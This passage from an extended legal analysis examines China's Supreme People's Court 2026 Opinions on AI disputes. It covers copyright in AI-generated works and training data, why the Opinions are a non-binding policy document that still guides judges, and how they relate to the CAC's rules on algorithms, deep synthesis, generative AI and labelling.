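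The two courts classified the platforms' conduct differently, but the facts also differed. Both results fit Article 12, under which courts consider who supplied the data and what each party did. The SPC could therefore write a rule on infringing output with some confidence. Luo's other possible disputes are harder to predict.

| Dispute | Do the Opinions answer it? |
|---|---|
| A user generates a near copy of Luo's fox and sells it | Yes, in Article 12 |
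| Luo makes a new picture with AI and a rival copies it | No |
| A developer trains a model on Luo's drawings, but it never produces anything similar | No |

### Can copyright protect what AI produces?

According to the drafters' commentary, Article 3 of the Copyright Law requires that a work be created by a human, be original, and have some form of expression. An AI picture clearly has a form, but it is harder to say whether the person who wrote the prompt created it. The law's implementing regulations define creation as intellectual activity that "directly" produces a work, a definition written long before machines could draw a picture from a person's description.

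In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court took a generous view, ruling that Li's picture of a young woman was a work of fine art and that Li was its author. Li had chosen the model, written prompts for what he did and did not want, and adjusted the settings. In court, changing a single prompt or setting produced a different picture. According to the court's summary, the judges reasoned that Li had made an intellectual contribution from the first idea to the final selection, and that his adjustments reflected his own aesthetic choices. The court ordered Liu to apologise and pay Li 500 yuan.

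A court in Changshu, in Jiangsu province, followed this approach for a picture of a half-heart floating on water, which its creator had made with an image generator and then edited. It ordered companies that had used the picture online to pay him 10,000 yuan. But it allowed them to keep a physical heart installation based on the same idea, because his copyright covered only the picture's particular expression. Even a claimant who wins may therefore get fairly narrow protection.

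Other claimants have lost because they could not show what they had contributed. A designer in Zhangjiagang, also in Jiangsu, had used AI to make pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs, and sued a company that sold similar chairs. She could neither reproduce the pictures nor provide original records of how she had made them, and the court refused protection. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, report two more refusals:

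- In September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court, which had ruled for Li two years earlier, rejected a claim because the claimant had not provided complete generation records.
- In November 2025 a court in Shanghai's Huangpu district held that unstructured, list-like prompts were only ideas, which copyright does not protect.

Most of the refusals can be read as courts applying the same test as the 2023 ruling and requiring better proof, so they do not show that courts have abandoned that ruling. The Huangpu decision is slightly different because it concerns the prompts, and somebody could own the copyright in a picture without owning the copyright in the prompts that produced it.

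Legal scholars disagree more deeply about the test. Zhang Jinping, in *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护* (2025), points out that courts have reasoned by analogy with photography. A photographer imagines a picture and the camera mechanically captures it, whereas an AI system fills in much of the picture. Zhang would still allow copyright if the person controlled the process enough for their idea to be an effective cause of the final expression, and would require creation records as proof. This standard could explain both Li's win and the later refusals.

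Wan Yong and Li Yalan of Renmin University take a stricter view in *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现* (2026). They argue that elaborate prompts do not necessarily make the output original, because the machine weakens the direct link between a person's actions and the output. They also think copyright law need not give the AI industry extra incentives. Their argument about originality is stronger for a user who writes a long prompt and accepts the first result than for one who rejects dozens of versions and repaints half of the final image.

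The drafters also said they left the question open because no country had yet laid down a rule on copyright in AI-generated content. That claim is too strong, because Britain, as Zhang notes, created a category of "computer-generated works" in 1988, although its legislators could not have had today's models in mind. The disagreement within China was a better reason to leave the question open.

### Is it lawful to train on protected works?

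The text of the Copyright Law is less favourable to AI developers than the personal information rules, which generally allow training on public posts within a reasonable scope. Copyright owners have the right to control copying of their works, and training normally involves copying. The law firm Han Kun, in *AI 纠纷解决（二）* (2026), warns that courts may well find that loading, analysing and storing works on a server without permission infringes this right.

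A developer would then need an exception. Article 24 of the law lists the permitted uses, such as private study, quotation and limited copying for classroom teaching or scientific research. Building a commercial chatbot does not fit easily into any of them. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026) notes that the law has no exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works.

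Read literally, then, the law seems to favour Luo, but the drafters recorded serious arguments on both sides. Those who would allow training compare it to human learning and say it does not interfere with the normal use of a work and usually does not reproduce it. Training also involves so many works, with such scattered owners, that asking each owner for permission would be extremely expensive.

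Opponents reply that models sometimes reproduce works from their training data or produce content that competes with those works. They think a single rule would be too crude, since commercial and non-commercial training may deserve different treatment. They also argue that the text of the law and its supporting regulations leaves no room for a training exception.

The cost argument shows that individual permission is impractical, but not that developers should pay nothing, because they could pay into a common fund. The comparison with learning is even weaker, because a student who studies Luo's drawings does not normally copy them onto a server and cannot draw foxes for a million customers a day.

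The Hangzhou Ultraman court suggested that training could count as fair use if the developer did not aim to use a work's original expression and did not unreasonably harm the owner. But the case was about what a platform's users had produced, so the remark did not decide whether building a large model on millions of works is legal. *人工智能数据训练的合理使用路径证成* (2025), an article in a Shandong university journal, contrasts the ruling with an American case in which the legal publisher behind Westlaw sued a start-up for training a search tool on its material, and the court rejected the fair use defence. The article favours fair use as the more flexible approach for China but acknowledges that the current wording is uncertain.

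The gap also complicates the evidence rule in Article 12, which requires a developer that denies copying Luo's fox to disclose its training sources. The developer would benefit from records showing that her drawings were never in the data, but records showing that they were would strengthen her claim over the output and could reveal a second possible infringement, on which the judge has no national guidance. As Zhao observes, documentation alone will not resolve the copyright questions.

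### Cases first, a rule later

On 20 April 2026, the SPC published a plan for protecting intellectual property through 2030 that covers the legal nature of AI output and the use of training material, according to the National Law Review. Less than five months later, the drafters of the Opinions told the adjudication committee that they could not yet see these issues clearly enough. They proposed to guide lower courts first with reference cases and replies on the Court Answers Platform, and to make a rule when conditions allowed. People's Court Daily reports that the committee fully endorsed this approach.

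This makes it hard for companies to plan. A design studio does not know whether a competitor may freely copy its AI-made posters, and a developer does not know whether a court will later find that it infringed millions of copyrights. The SPC has not set a date for its rule, so the uncertainty could last for years.

The SPC's caution is easier to defend for AI output than for training. If it had immediately turned Li's 2023 win into a national rule, it might have said little about records, which later cases showed to be essential. Businesses can also reduce this risk themselves. The studio can save its prompts and drafts, edit its posters by hand, and agree with clients on who may use them. A contract cannot stop an outsider from copying, but good records give the studio a reasonable chance in court.

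Judges will probably learn less about training by waiting. Luo may never discover that her drawings were in a dataset, especially if the model produces nothing similar, so she is unlikely to sue. Meanwhile, developers keep training models without paying artists, and every new product built on those models makes a later ban more expensive. The lack of a rule therefore tends to favour developers in practice, even though the text of the law tends to favour owners.

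An early rule could also have been too strict or too permissive. A strict rule might have pushed Chinese developers to train abroad or on poorer data, and a permissive one might have removed the pressure on them to negotiate licences. But the SPC could have settled only part of the question, for example by telling judges how to treat developers who copy from pirated sites or ignore an owner's explicit refusal.

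### Are these questions for a legislature?

Courts can answer most of the question about AI output. To decide whether Li's adjustments made him an author, judges apply the words "original" and "creation" to the facts, as they had to do with photographs. Only a new kind of right, such as one in pictures that nobody meaningfully designed, would clearly need legislation.

Training is harder for the SPC to settle alone. The court has read fair use broadly before. In 2011, also in a set of opinions, it told courts they could recognise fair uses outside the statutory list in special circumstances when innovation required it. However, the 2020 amendment added a final item to the list, for "other circumstances" set out in laws or administrative regulations. This suggests that legislators wanted the NPC or the State Council to create new exceptions, though the SPC continues to refine the existing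 ones. Lexis China's *SPC Amends Judicial Interpretation on Copyright Civil Disputes* (2026) reports that a revised judicial interpretation covering fair use took effect on 1 September 2026. Six days later, the drafters of the Opinions still treated training as unresolved.

A legislature could also choose solutions that a court cannot. *AIGC著作权保护与知识生产的体系冲突及协调路径* (Cao Bo, 2026) opposes copyright in AI output and proposes a system to compensate the people whose work developers use for training. Cao would protect only collections that a person made by selecting and arranging AI content, and would let others use these under a statutory licence, which normally lets users pay a fee instead of getting permission. A judge can award Luo damages, but cannot set up a fund, fix a rate for every illustrator in the country or appoint someone to collect the money.

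Xiao Youdan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences doubts that anyone can write such rules quickly. In Yicai's *AI知识产权保护写入“十五五”规划，生成物权利归属成关键难题* (2026), he recommends starting with workable rules in priority areas and developing them through cases, pilot projects and industry standards. Provinces cannot change national copyright law, but Guangdong published an intellectual property plan on 17 November that addresses copyright ownership of AI output, according to the provincial news site Southcn's *聚焦人工智能产出物版权归属 广东将深化数据知识产权试点* (2026).

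The State Council could act sooner than the NPC, because Article 24 allows exceptions made by administrative regulation. It could permit some kinds of training, with conditions, without waiting for an AI law. Its intellectual property plan, published in summer 2026, calls for a copyright system suited to the development of AI.

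## Do the Opinions bind lower courts?

The Opinions do not formally bind lower courts. A Chinese judge cannot use them as the legal basis of a judgment, and a losing party cannot win an appeal merely by showing that the judge ignored them. In practice, most judges will probably follow them, because the judges who hear appeals work from the same document. Zhao likewise writes that the Opinions create no new law but carry significant practical authority.

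The distinction matters most where the SPC went beyond the wording of the statutes, as in Article 7's notice rule for chatbots.

### Where the power to interpret comes from

In June 1981 the NPC Standing Committee passed a resolution that divided the work of interpreting statutes. The committee kept cases where a law's limits need further definition or the law needs supplementing. It left the SPC to interpret questions that arise when courts apply laws in trials, a power the Organic Law also grants.

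Article 119 of the Legislation Law limits the SPC's power to issue judicial interpretations. They should mainly address specific statutory provisions and fit the purpose, principles and original intent of the legislation. The SPC must file each one with the Standing Committee within 30 days of publishing it, and lower courts may not issue any.

Article 119 also requires the SPC to ask the Standing Committee for a legislative interpretation or propose a bill in the two situations that Article 48 describes. One is when the specific meaning of a provision needs further clarification. The other is when new circumstances have arisen since the law was passed and it is necessary to clarify which law applies.

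Read strictly, this would leave the SPC little to do, since almost every hard case depends on what a provision means. In practice, the court interprets statutes all the time. It issued 15 judicial interpretations in 2025, according to Zhu's *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II*. These documents are not tied to a single case but draw on many earlier ones, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Remarks on the Amended Arbitration Law*. They are one of the SPC's most important ways of getting courts to apply the law uniformly.

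### Why "opinions" are not an interpretation

The SPC issued its rules on judicial interpretation in 2007 and last amended them in 2021. Article 5 gives judicial interpretations legal force. "Opinions" are not one of the five forms that Article 6 allows, which are usually translated as interpretations, provisions, rules, replies and decisions.

A document's title did not always show whether it was a judicial interpretation. In 1988 the SPC issued "opinions" on China's first general civil statute, and courts treated them as an interpretation for three decades. The SPC later fixed the forms an interpretation can take, so readers can now usually tell from the first page whether a document is one.

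The document number also suggests that the Opinions are not a judicial interpretation. Judicial interpretations carry the prefix "Fashi", roughly "court interpretation", as in the 2021 rules on facial recognition, Fashi [2021] No. 15. The Opinions are numbered Fafa [2026] No. 10, and "Fafa" means only that the court issued the document.

| | Judicial interpretation | Judicial policy document |
|---|---|---|
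| Usual number | Fashi | Fafa |
| Title | One of five permitted forms | Often "opinions" |
| Approval | Full adjudication committee | Adjudication committee or the SPC's Party group |
| Legal force | Yes | No |
| Use in a civil judgment | Legal basis | Reasoning only |

The adjudication committee's approval therefore did not make the Opinions a judicial interpretation. Susan Finder, in Supreme People's Court Monitor (2026), presumes that the draft went to the committee because it addressed substantive legal questions, whereas the Party group approves some documents on broader policy.

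The preamble describes the Opinions' purpose as guiding the courts, although the subject did not prevent the SPC from issuing an interpretation instead. Article 6 of the SPC's rules allows an interpretation on how to apply the law to a type of case, and AI disputes could count as a type. Much of the Opinions' wording would also suit an interpretation. In the official text, courts "should" find that certain conduct violates privacy, and they are to support certain claims "in accordance with law".

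### What a judge may cite

In 2009 the SPC issued a judicial interpretation, Fashi [2009] No. 14, on what judges may cite in their judgments. Under Article 4, a civil judgment should cite statutes, legislative interpretations or judicial interpretations as its basis, and may also cite administrative and local regulations that apply to the case. For criminal judgments, Article 3 lists only statutes and the two kinds of interpretation.

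Under Article 6, a judge who needs another normative document can use it to support the reasoning after reviewing it and finding it lawful and valid. The Opinions fit this category, and the adjudication committee member quoted in People's Court Daily used the same term for them. Article 13 of the SPC's 2018 guidance on writing judgments confirms this use, because it lists the court's documents on trial work that are not judicial interpretations among the materials judges may use to support their reasons.

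A Chinese judgment normally sets out the facts, the court's reasons, and then a list of the provisions that form the legal basis for the decision. The Opinions can appear in the reasons but not in that list. A judge ruling for a woman whose voice someone cloned could use Article 4 of the Opinions to explain why timbre and intonation make a voice recognisable, but would have to list Article 1023 of the Civil Code as the legal basis.

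Article 7 makes this harder because the SPC cited a statutory basis, Article 1195 of the Civil Code, only for cases in which a user maliciously tricks the chatbot. When the chatbot produces the content by itself, as in Chen's case, the provider must bear liability "in accordance with law", but the article does not specify which law. People's Court Daily says courts can apply the Article 1195 rule to generative AI "by reference", the usual Chinese legal phrase for extending a rule to a similar case.

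A judge who follows Article 7 in Chen's case still has to choose a provision. The safest choice is probably the general fault rule in Article 1165, with the company's failure to act on her notice as the evidence of fault. Another judge might cite Article 1195 by analogy. Both could reach the same result, but the choice affects whether Chen can recover the money she lost before she sent her notice, because fault under Article 1165 does not depend on a notice.

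The citation rules also limit how courts can use Article 20, which covers crimes committed with AI. A court could mention it when explaining a sentence, but could not convict anyone under it.

### Why the court chose the weaker form

According to Finder, the SPC intends judicial interpretations to last a long time, so they are often slow to draft, which made a policy document seem more suitable. She says this choice fits the court's general practice. When a new initiative has a broad enough impact, SPC leaders may issue a policy document to clarify the policy and give courts various kinds of guidance.

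For AI, permanence is the more convincing of the two reasons. A rule that suits the chatbots of 2026 may not suit those of 2029, so if the SPC expects to change its mind, it has good reason to avoid a form that judges must apply and litigants can cite. Speed is less convincing because the drafting took at least eight months, which is not especially quick, and the SPC has sometimes produced interpretations under time pressure.

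The Opinions also leave gaps that the SPC plans to fill piece by piece. Finder notes that the SPC's official policy is for the People's Court Case Database and the Court Answers Platform to work together as an "integrated guidance product". Such a system is easier to build around a flexible document than around a formal interpretation, which later guidance would have to match.

The flexibility makes rulings harder for litigants to predict. A company that invests in a complaints system because of Article 7 cannot be certain that a court will excuse it from liability for what happened before a complaint. If the SPC had put the same rule in an interpretation, the company's lawyer could cite it as law.

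### Why judges will usually follow them anyway

Under the Chinese constitution, the SPC supervises lower courts, whereas higher prosecutors' offices lead the offices below them. The SPC therefore cannot simply order a judge in Sichuan to decide for one side. It influences judges through appeals, internal review and the tools they use to research a case.

**Appeal and retrial.** Under the Civil Procedure Law, an appeal court should correct a judgment that misapplied the law. Ignoring the Opinions is not a separate ground of appeal, but the appeal judges also have to interpret the Civil Code, and the SPC has told them its view. After the appeal, a party can apply for a retrial if the judgment definitely misapplied the law. Under the SPC's interpretation of the Civil Procedure Law, this includes a ruling that plainly contradicts the legislators' intent. This test is harder to meet than persuading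 an appeal court to read the law differently.

Prosecutors can also challenge a final judgment through a formal protest. Zhu reports that courts heard 8,728 protest cases in 2025 and revised 3,992 judgments. These figures cover all subjects, and nothing suggests that many of the cases involved AI.

The SPC itself can correct very few judgments. It accepted 29,154 cases in 2025, according to its work report, or about one for every 1,300 that courts accepted nationwide. Whether judges follow the Opinions in practice depends mostly on intermediate and high courts.

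SPC president Zhang Jun has promoted a system called *yuehe*, under which court leaders review draft judgments before the court issues them. A leader who disagrees with a draft can ask the judges to reconsider or send the case to a meeting of experienced judges. The hardest cases go to the court's adjudication committee, whose decision the trial panel must carry out under Article 39 of the Organic Law. Internal review is probably the strongest pressure on a judge who wants to depart from the Opinions, because it happens before anyone outside the court sees the judgment.

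**Case-quality evaluation.** Courts measure their work partly by how often higher courts change their judgments or send them back. A judge with many reversals may look careless, so following SPC guidance is safer. This pressure may have eased somewhat since late 2024, when the SPC said it would stop ranking the provincial high courts and drop unnecessary appraisals. Rules from 2015 also protect judges from discipline over a reading of the law that they can reasonably explain.

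Since July 2020, SPC guidance has required judges to look for similar cases in several situations, including when the rules for deciding a case are unclear or not yet uniform. Many AI disputes meet that description. Judges should follow the SPC's guiding cases unless those cases conflict with newer law or have been replaced. They may use other rulings as a reference.

The SPC's 2024 rules for the People's Court Case Database require judges to search it and consult similar cases. Judges may use a database case in their reasoning but not as the legal basis for a decision, and must respond in the judgment if a party relies on one. The rules also require judges to decide strictly according to statutes, judicial interpretations and normative documents. The SPC therefore expects judges to follow documents such as the Opinions, even though its citation rules bar judges from including them in a judgment's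 final list of provisions.

Judges can use the **Court Answers Platform** to ask how to apply a rule, and judges with relevant expertise reply. The SPC's latest annual figures show over 890,000 responses, up from 694,000 the year before. By comparison, the database added about 5,300 cases. Zhu notes that most of the answers are not public. Judges cannot cite an answer as the basis of a judgment, but a judge who has just received one is likely to follow it. The parties may never learn that the answer influenced their case and so have no chance to argue against it.

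Article 22 of the Opinions directs courts to make full use of the case database and to strengthen guidance through cases, so that judges apply the law uniformly and the rules on AI improve. When an important AI case moves up to an intermediate or high court under Part Five, that court can give the first ruling on a new question instead of waiting to correct a lower court's ruling.

It is unclear how far the Opinions bind anyone outside the court system. Supreme People's Court Monitor describes this as unclear even for judicial interpretations. If an AI company and a business customer take their contract dispute to arbitration, the arbitrators can read the Opinions as a guide to Chinese law, but the SPC does not supervise arbitrators as it does judges.

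### A judge who rejects the notice rule

Suppose the provider in Chen's case had blocked the false statement the day after her notice, so that she lost only the first client, worth 50,000 yuan. She sues for that sum in a primary court. The provider replies that it owes nothing under Article 7 because it acted promptly once she complained.

The presiding judge, Deng, thinks the notice rule is wrong for chatbots because the company built the system that wrote the accusation. She wants to award Chen the full amount.

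Deng first has to address the SPC's reasons. Zhou Jiahai, head of the court's research office, explained them when the Opinions came out, according to China Central Television. A model's output depends on its training data, its parameters and the user's prompt. Providers cannot know in advance what every user will type, and there is far too much output for them to predict, check and block each infringing answer. But once a victim has complained, a provider can and should act.

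Deng could accept all of this and still rule for Chen. Zhou explained why a company cannot check every answer, but it can still take general precautions. It could, for example, stop its chatbot from accusing private individuals of crimes unless it finds a reliable source. Under Article 3 of the Opinions, judges are to consider which precautions were technically possible.

Because the law is unsettled, Deng must then search for similar cases. If the company relies on a case in the database in which the court excused a provider that had acted promptly, she has to explain why she is not following it. Her draft goes to the head of her division, who may send it to the court's adjudication committee. If the committee prefers the SPC's approach, Deng's panel must follow it and rule against Chen.

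If the draft stands, the court awards Chen 50,000 yuan and lists Article 1165 as a legal basis. It cannot list the Opinions as one. The company has 15 days to appeal. If it does not appeal, the judgment becomes final and Chen can enforce it.

If the company does appeal, the result is likely to depend on how Deng explained her decision.

| Deng's main reason | Likely result on appeal |
|---|---|
| The company knew of similar false accusations and skipped a cheap filter | Good chance of surviving, because Article 3 of the Opinions supports it |
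| The notice rule does not apply to chatbots, and the company failed to take ordinary care | Uncertain; the appeal court may reject the first half and still uphold the award |
| A company must pay for whatever its chatbot says, careless or not | Reversal, because Article 1166 of the Civil Code requires a statute for this |

Only the middle row tests the force of the Opinions, because in the first row Deng can reach her result without departing from them, and in the third she would lose even if the SPC had never published them.

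In the middle row, an intermediate court that agrees with the SPC could still uphold the award if it found that the company had been careless in March, because Chinese appeal courts may correct flawed reasoning and leave a correct result in place. If the court found no carelessness, it would reverse on the ground that Deng had misapplied the Civil Code, and it would not need to accuse her of disobeying the SPC.

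Deng is unlikely to face discipline, since she can explain her reading, but the reversal may still worsen her court's statistics. If the appeal court agrees with her, the company would have six months to apply to the provincial high court for a retrial. Even if Chen won completely, the ruling would not bind the next judge with a similar case, and the SPC would be unlikely to add to the database a ruling that rejected its own rule.

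Opinions of this type have influenced judgments before. In 2013 the Beijing High Court ruled on a novelist's case against Google for scanning her book, and took the same approach to fair use as the SPC's 2011 opinions. It accepted that a use not listed in the statute could sometimes be fair, although it ruled that Google's copying was not. The 2011 opinions were a policy document, but they helped the court accept an argument that the statute's text seemed to exclude.

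### Judgments since September 2026

By early December 2026, the Opinions had been in force for only three months, and press coverage was still mainly about their text rather than judgments applying them. A first-instance trial can take six months, so many cases filed after 7 September would not yet have reached judgment.

The influence of the Opinions will be hard to measure even with time, because a judge can follow them closely while citing only the Civil Code, and many judgments are never published. According to Zhu, courts put almost 11 million judgments online in 2025, while they concluded 36.2 million trial and enforcement matters. The first clear examples may come from the SPC, which promised in March to publish representative AI cases, MLex reported. Those cases would show how the SPC wants judges to use its rules, but not how often judges do so.

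### Is the court making law?

Scholars have long criticised the SPC for writing general rules in the style of a legislature. That criticism has some force here, because the Opinions are set out in numbered articles, cover disputes that have not happened yet, and decide who bears certain losses. The public had no chance to comment on a draft. The SPC's rules on judicial interpretation allow it to invite public comments when an interpretation affects people's vital interests, but do not require it to. By issuing a policy document instead of an interpretation, the court avoided even the expectation that it would invite comments.

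Supporters of the Opinions have described them in ways that could help critics. In Guangming Daily, Fang Jianzhong praised them for filling a gap in the rules for judging AI cases and for giving courts a standard that goes far beyond guidance on individual cases. If the SPC filled a gap in the rules, it is difficult to say that it only applied existing rules.

The SPC replies in its release that it only applied existing laws, and Sun Haoliang takes the same view in Legal Daily. The citation rules support the SPC's position, because no judge can decide a case on the Opinions alone. Every judgment has to rest on existing legislation or a formal interpretation.

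This reply works well for most of the 24 articles. A cloned voice is still a voice under Article 1023 of the Civil Code, whether or not the SPC provides a test for recognising it. The reply works less well for the part of Article 7 that covers what a chatbot produces by itself, because the SPC named no provision as the basis for that part. A critic could add that chatbots are the kind of new circumstance covered by Article 48 of the Legislation Law, so the SPC should have asked the Standing Committee. The SPC could answer that courts must decide these cases now, and that judges everywhere use analogy when a statute does not quite fit.

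The dispute also affects cases that began before September 2026. If the Opinions only explain what the Civil Code has always meant, a judge can apply them to a false accusation that a chatbot generated in 2025. If they made new law, doing so would be unfair to whichever side relied on the old law, and Chinese legislation is not normally retroactive. The SPC therefore has a practical reason, as well as a constitutional one, to insist that it made no new law.

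Even if the SPC was only interpreting the law, as it claims, the complaint about public comment is still valid. When a statute allows several readings, someone has to choose one, and the choice in Article 7 can cost a person like Chen 50,000 yuan. The SPC could have published a draft without giving up that claim.

### How the legislature can correct the court

The Standing Committee can overrule the Opinions at any time by passing a statute or a legislative interpretation. It also has a less drastic option called recording and review, in which the SPC files its documents and the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission checks whether they conflict with the law. The commission may require amendments to judicial interpretations, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor. Certain state bodies can demand a review, and citizens can suggest one.

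The recording and review system no longer covers only interpretations. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report* (2026) notes that in March the court newly emphasized bringing its normative documents into the system. This matters for the Opinions because the SPC could otherwise escape scrutiny by choosing a less formal title. Someone who believes that Article 7 contradicts the Civil Code could write to the commission to request a review.

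An earlier case suggests that such a letter can help get a judicial interpretation changed. Under a 2003 interpretation, courts calculated compensation for death and disability differently for urban and rural residents, so a farmer's family could receive much less than a city family for the same accident. Citizens asked for a review, and the Legislative Affairs Commission reported in January 2021 that it had recommended a change. The SPC introduced a single standard from 1 May 2022, after the unequal rule had been in use for 18 years.

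## How do the Opinions fit with the AI rules regulators had already issued?

When the SPC published the Opinions, regulators had been writing rules on AI for more than four years. In 2017 the State Council called for a system of AI laws, ethical norms and policies, as Fang Jianzhong recalls in Guangming Daily. No comprehensive law followed, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and other agencies regulated one type of AI service after another. Their rules govern how companies run these services but contain very little on who compensates a person harmed by one, which is the main subject of the Opinions.

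### Five sets of rules

The CAC issued all five sets jointly with other government bodies. The last column shows where the Opinions deal with a related problem from the victim's side.

| Rules on | In force since | Issued by | Related article of the Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | CAC and three others | 9, on unfair pricing |
| Deep synthesis | January 2023 | CAC and two others | 4, on cloned faces and voices |
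| Generative AI services | August 2023 | CAC and six others | 7, on harmful output |
| Labelling of AI content | September 2025 | CAC and three others | 9, on fake celebrity sellers |
| Human-like interactive services | July 2026 | CAC and four others | 3, the general fault rule |

The rules on recommendation algorithms cover software that chooses what people see, for example in video feeds, search results and online shops. The law firm Han Kun summarises the main duties. A company whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file its algorithm with the authorities and carry out a security assessment. It must let users turn off personalised recommendations, and it may not use their shopping habits to charge them unreasonably different prices.

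"Deep synthesis" is the regulators' term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound and video. The CAC and two ministries issued rules for it on 25 November 2022 (Latham & Watkins, 2023), five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The filing duty also covers companies that supply the technology to other businesses. Services that swap faces or synthesise voices must label the result if it could confuse people. An app that lets users edit a person's face or voice must also prompt them to get that person's separate consent.

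The 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Many of the duties concern content, such as Article 4's ban on generating material that incites subversion or promotes terrorism. Article 4 also requires companies to take steps against discrimination when they choose training data and design models. Services that can influence public opinion need a security assessment and a filing. A provider that discovers illegal output must deal with it and adjust the model to prevent it from recurring. Han Kun advises providers to keep a register of where their training data came from.

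Since September 2025, providers have had to attach two kinds of label to AI-generated content: an explicit label that people can see or hear, such as a caption or spoken notice, and an implicit label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Online platforms that distribute the content also have checking duties. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect at the same time and sets out the technical details.

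The newest rules cover AI companions, virtual partners and similar services that offer continuing emotional interaction. A provider must assess a service's safety at launch and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The provider may not aim to replace users' social lives or make them dependent, and may not offer virtual intimate relationships to minors. If a user clearly says they intend suicide or self-harm, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

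Regulators also issued two broader documents in 2026. The industry ministry and nine other bodies released trial measures on AI ethics review, which apply to universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies. The CAC and two other bodies published guidance on the use and development of AI agents, as Merits & Tree reported in its May newsletter.

### What regulators do and what courts do

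Unfair pricing shows how regulators and courts divide the work. A booking app might charge a regular customer 40 yuan more than others for the same hotel room, without good reason. The 2022 algorithm rules already prohibited this, but they leave the penalty to other laws and regulations. A regulator can order the company to stop, and any fine goes to the state. The customer can recover the 40 yuan only through a refund, a settlement or a civil claim, and Article 9 of the Opinions supports such a claim.

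Regulators can act before anyone has been harmed, and against many companies at once. In July 2026 the CAC announced that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree. These totals do not show how many of the products had harmed anyone, or whether any victim received money.

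A court waits for someone to sue, hears both sides and decides one dispute. It can order compensation and an apology, which regulators ordinarily cannot. But courts do not always act later than regulators, because a judge can stop a deepfake before trial under Article 8 of the Opinions, and regulators often start an investigation only after a complaint.

A company may face both regulatory and civil proceedings over the same conduct. Under Article 187 of the Civil Code, paying a fine does not cancel its duty to compensate the victim. If the company cannot afford both the fine and the compensation, its assets go to the victim first.

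### Why ministries could not decide who pays

The Legislation Law reserves the civil system for statute and also limits what ministries can put in their rules. Under Article 91, departmental rules must implement statutes or State Council regulations, decisions or orders. Without a basis in one of these, they may not reduce people's rights or add to their duties.

Where no statute or administrative regulation covers the conduct, a ministry's own rules can provide only for a warning, public criticism or a fine, which the State Council generally caps at 100,000 yuan. The algorithm rules set the same maximum for some other breaches. To impose heavier penalties, regulators have to rely on a statute such as the Cybersecurity Law.

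The SPC did not say why the preamble to the Opinions lists eight statutes and none of the CAC's AI rules. According to People's Court Daily, the drafting group studied AI policy documents as well as laws, so it did not overlook the rules. The SPC most likely left them out because it has the power to interpret statutes as courts apply them, while ministries interpret the rules they issue. A civil judgment also needs a statutory basis.

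The SPC may also have had a practical reason not to base its guidance on the CAC's rules, since doing so would have made it harder for judges to question those rules later. A company that regulators punish can challenge the penalty in court. Under the Administrative Litigation Law, judges treat departmental rules as a reference and need not apply one that conflicts with a statute.

The 2023 measures and the preamble to the Opinions nevertheless both cite the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The CAC's December 2025 draft of the rules on human-like services also cited the Civil Code. Regulators and judges therefore often apply the same statutes, but for different purposes.

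### When breaking a rule helps to prove fault

A claimant has to show that a company was careless, and the regulators' rules give judges a specific list of what a careful company should have done. Zhao expects courts to consider a company's safeguards, technical records and responses to complaints when they judge its liability.

In the Guangzhou Ultraman case, for example, the company lacked the complaint channel, user warnings and labels that regulators' rules already required of every provider serving the public. The judges therefore did not have to invent a standard of care for image services.

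The importance of such a breach depends on how a court approaches liability. Covington's *China GenAI litigation update* (2026) finds two approaches in earlier copyright cases. Under one, the provider was liable for infringing output whether or not it could control that output, and its precautions affected only the damages. Under the other, the court examined fault before deciding whether the provider was liable. Article 12 of the Opinions, which ties liability to control and duty of care, is closer to the second approach. This makes regulatory compliance more important, since a missing precaution can now decide whether the provider is liable.

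Scholars differ on how far labelling duties extend into private law. Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong, in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源* (2025), argue that people who use generative AI normally have a private-law duty to label what they make and check the results. Liu and Ma derive this duty from a general duty to avoid endangering others. In their view, someone who publishes an unlabelled deepfake has broken a duty to the people it may harm as well as a duty to the regulator.

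*AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, an article in a Beijing Institute of Technology journal, is more cautious. It criticises the labelling measures for overlapping duties, inconsistent standards and a lack of remedies, and finds a missing label difficult to connect with liability for infringement. It therefore recommends that courts not extend the role of labels in civil disputes too far.

The cautious view is more convincing where the label would have made no difference. If an image service copies an illustrator's drawing, a "made with AI" caption would neither prevent the copying nor make it lawful. But if an unlabelled fake video persuades viewers that a doctor endorses a medicine, the missing label helped deceive them. A breach of a regulator's rule is good evidence of fault when the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, but the claimant still has to prove that the breach contributed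 to the harm.

### Why obeying the rules is not a complete defence

A company that has met its regulatory duties has evidence that it took care, but it can still lose a lawsuit. For example, a correctly labelled deepfake can violate the rights of the person it depicts.

A filing or security assessment doesn't prove that every answer a service gives is acceptable. Regulators look at the service as a whole, whereas a court looks at the output that harmed a particular person. Under guidance that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, a service can pass the sampling test if at least 90% of the sampled answers are acceptable.

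The test also focuses on the regulators' own concerns, such as political content and discrimination. If the provider in Chen's case produced its filing record, she could ask whether anyone had tested the chatbot for false accusations against private individuals, and the record would help the provider only if someone had.

The Hangzhou court's decision in Liang's case shows what a stronger defence looks like. The company argued that it had fully met its duty of care. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* explains that the court divided the provider's obligations into three types. Providers must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits, clearly warn users that answers may be wrong, and use the technical measures common in the industry to make answers more reliable.

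These obligations overlap with the 2023 measures, which also ban illegal content and require steps to improve accuracy. But the court examined what the company had done, such as the warnings it displayed. A provider that ignored a known fault would have had a much weaker defense, even if it had completed every filing.

### Who is the "provider"?

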